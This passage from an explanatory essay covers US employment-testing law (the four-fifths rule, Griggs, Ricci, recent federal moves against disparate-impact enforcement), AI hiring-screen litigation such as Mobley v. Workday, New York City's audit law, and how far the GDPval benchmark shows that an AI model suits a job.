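| Criterion-related | Scores predict or correlate with important parts of the work | People with higher test scores later make fewer mistakes | 34 |
| Content | The test represents important parts of the job | Applicants type a letter like those the office sends | 19 |
| Construct | The test measures a characteristic that matters for the job | A test measures attention to detail, and studies show that typists need it | 25 |

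Employers only have to show that a test is job-related if it has an adverse impact. As a rule of thumb, federal agencies treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants pass, the ratio is 40/60, or 0.67, which is below the 0.8 threshold.

The four-fifths rule is easy to calculate but doesn't account for chance. Suppose two groups of 20 applicants each have a true pass rate of 60%. The second group's observed pass rate will still fall below four-fifths of the first group's about one time in five. With 10,000 applicants in each group, pass rates of 60% and 50% give a ratio of 0.83, which satisfies the rule even though chance can't explain a difference of 1,000 people. Courts therefore often look at statistical significance as well.

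General ability tests usually fail the four-fifths rule. In the studies that Neisser and colleagues reviewed, Black and white Americans' average IQs differed by one standard deviation. With a gap that size, a pass mark that half of the higher-scoring group reaches will admit only 16% of the other group, a ratio of 0.32. To raise the ratio to 0.8, the employer would have to pass about 96% of the higher-scoring group, and the test would then screen out few applicants. The gap among applicants for a particular job may be smaller, but most employers who use such a test should expect to have to justify it.

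### Ricci and the New Haven firefighters

An employer may want to discard test results that differ between groups. In 2003 New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters promotion exams. On the lieutenant exam, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 32% of Black and 20% of Hispanic candidates. The city feared a disparate-impact suit, so it discarded the results and promoted nobody. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter then sued.

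In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that discarding the results was racial discrimination. The city could lawfully discard them only if it had a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise have lost a disparate-impact case, and unequal pass rates alone weren't enough. The company that wrote the exams had interviewed officers, ridden along with them on duty and based the questions on the department's own training materials.

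After *Ricci*, an employer has good reason to gather evidence that a test is valid before anyone takes it, because both using the results and discarding them can lead to a lawsuit.

### Whether the rule did more good than harm

*Albemarle* supports the view that the *Griggs* rule made employers look for evidence. The mill had used its tests for years but commissioned a study only shortly before trial. Without *Griggs*, it would have had little reason to do so. Studying the job can also improve a test, because an employer may find that it has been testing vocabulary for a job that is mostly repairing pumps.

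The main complaint about the Guidelines is cost. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the federal government on the law, argued that ordinary employers can't understand the requirements and that the requirements discourage new methods of hiring. The Office was making a case against the Guidelines, but small employers do have a problem. A firm with 20 clerks can't collect enough data for a convincing criterion study, so it may give up a useful test and rely on the owner's impression in an interview, which probably predicts job performance less well.

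Critics such as Bryan O'Keefe and Richard Vedder, writing in 2008, also argue that *Griggs* helped make college degrees a substitute for ability tests, at great expense to students. This is plausible because employers can let universities do the selecting. But *Griggs* struck down a diploma requirement along with the tests, so degree requirements have no special legal protection. The timing doesn't fit well either. The earnings advantage of American college graduates fell in the 1970s and rose sharply in the 1980s, and economists usually attribute both changes to the supply of graduates and the demand for their skills. *Griggs* may have increased the demand for degrees, but there is no good estimate of how much.

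### The federal retreat since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritize disparate-impact enforcement, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) reports. On 4 June 2026 the EEOC's chair signed a plan to drop the theory from investigations and never sue under it, according to The Employer Handbook's *The DOJ Called the EEOC’s Disparate-Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026).

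Five days later the Office of Legal Counsel published its opinion, which the EEOC's chair had requested. It argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will hire by race, and that the government may not pressure them to do so. It would therefore let employers defend any practice that is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. It presumes that aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements are related to the job.

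Duke Power lost its case over those two kinds of requirement. The Office of Legal Counsel tries to reconcile its view with *Griggs* by arguing that the risk of intentional discrimination at Dan River was serious, given the plant's segregated jobs and the date the company introduced the tests. This may well be true, but the Supreme Court accepted the finding that the company had no such intent and still ruled for the workers.

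Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reply that the opinion misdescribes how the burden of proof works and misreads the statute, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). The three steps support their first point, because an employer whose test produces unequal results can still win if the test is job-related.

The federal personnel office, OPM, has removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 to rescind its part of the Guidelines, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. But two weeks after the Office of Legal Counsel called the Guidelines unconstitutional, another government office renewed approval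 of their record-keeping requirements until June 2029 (DirectEmployers, 2026).

Neither the executive order nor the opinion changes Title VII, so workers can still sue under it. States can also enforce their own laws. An employer that stops validating its tests because the EEOC has lost interest could still lose in court.

### AI tools that screen applicants

Software that scores job applications is an employment test, even if the applicant never sees a question. The leading American case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued in 2023, claiming that Workday's software had discriminated against him (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). Workday sells the software to employers and doesn't do the hiring itself.

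More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim in the case against Workday, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). In November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse permission for larger ones. The dispute covers three features: one compares a CV with a job posting, one measures how well an application fits the job, and one finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says two companies built them, each customer decides whether and how to use them, and there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined the age claim. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

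The requirement to identify a specific practice is hard for these applicants to meet. The workers at Dan River knew which tests they had to pass, but someone rejected by email may not know whether software ranked the application or whether a person ever read it. The employer and the software company are much more likely to have records that show this.

If the case reaches the second step, Workday's point about its customers could work against it. One study can't easily validate a feature with more than 11,500 potential users, each with different jobs and settings, for the same reason that a study of senior mill workers didn't justify a test for beginners. Someone would also have to check whether applicants whose CVs better match the job posting go on to do the job better, because a good match isn't evidence of good work. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion doesn't address age discrimination.

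New York City has tried to regulate such tools before anyone sues. Since July 2023, employers that rely heavily on automated hiring tools have had to get an independent audit every year, publish the results and notify applicants. The auditor calculates the same ratio of selection rates as in the four-fifths rule, but the city doesn't require the ratio to reach 0.8.

Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024 and found published audits from only 18. The others may not have violated the law, which covers only tools that replace or substantially assist a human decision and lets employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. Enforcement has also been weak. City officials looked at 32 companies and found one apparent violation. The state comptroller's staff examined the same companies for a December 2025 audit and found at least 17.

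Even perfect compliance would leave out half of what *Griggs* requires, because the audit covers unequal results but not whether the tool picks good workers. A program that chose applicants by coin toss would do very well on the audit, since it would select applicants from every group at about the same rate.

### Evidence that an AI model suits a job

A company that gives work to an AI model also needs to know whether the test it used to choose the model measures the ability to do that work. The model has no right to fair treatment, so Title VII doesn't apply to the choice, but customers and colleagues suffer if the company chooses badly. A high score on a general benchmark, like a high score on the Wonderlic test that Duke Power used, doesn't by itself show ability to do a particular job.

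With *GDPval*, OpenAI tried to build a test from the work itself. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. From the occupations in each sector that are done mostly on a computer, they picked about five with the highest total wages, 44 in all. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, were digital. They took the tasks from a US government database and used a language model to classify which were digital.

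Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on documents, spreadsheets, designs and other work they had produced. A task would take a professional seven hours on average. The writers matched each task to the government's description of the occupation. Other experts rated how representative each task was, and each went through about five human reviews. This process is close to the Guidelines' content route, and much more careful than collecting whatever exam questions are available.

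For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating, while Claude was better at layout. Both models are now old, and by December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2. Claude's result is more credible because OpenAI was reporting that a competitor had beaten its own models.

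Patwardhan and colleagues also improved GPT-5's win rate by five points with a prompt that told it to check its work and its formatting. A company that tests with a careless prompt may therefore reject a model that could do the job.

The grading is imprecise. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time. Graders may also have recognised some models, since OpenAI's models often used long dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. A loss caused by an ugly slide also lowers a model's win rate as much as one caused by a wrong dose of medicine, although an employer would care far more about the wrong dose.

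The overall result also says little about any one occupation. The 220 graded tasks include only five per occupation, so for a model that wins half the time, the typical error from the choice of tasks is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 5) = 0.22

or 22 percentage points. An accounting firm can't tell from five tasks whether a model is a good accountant.

GDPval also leaves out much of what people do at work. Each task comes with full instructions and all the necessary files, whereas an employee often has to find out what the client wants. No task requires talking to colleagues, using company software or drawing on unwritten knowledge. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave a model less context, it did worse. Under the content route, GDPval is therefore good evidence that a model can produce a report or a spreadsheet from a clear request, but weak evidence that it can replace the person who usually produces them.

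A company that tests models on its own past projects could include unclear requests and compare the results with later outcomes, such as corrections or complaints. It should also test a cheaper model with lower benchmark scores to see whether the higher scores are necessary. Duke Power could have learned that its diploma rule was unnecessary by looking at the men without diplomas who were already running the plant.
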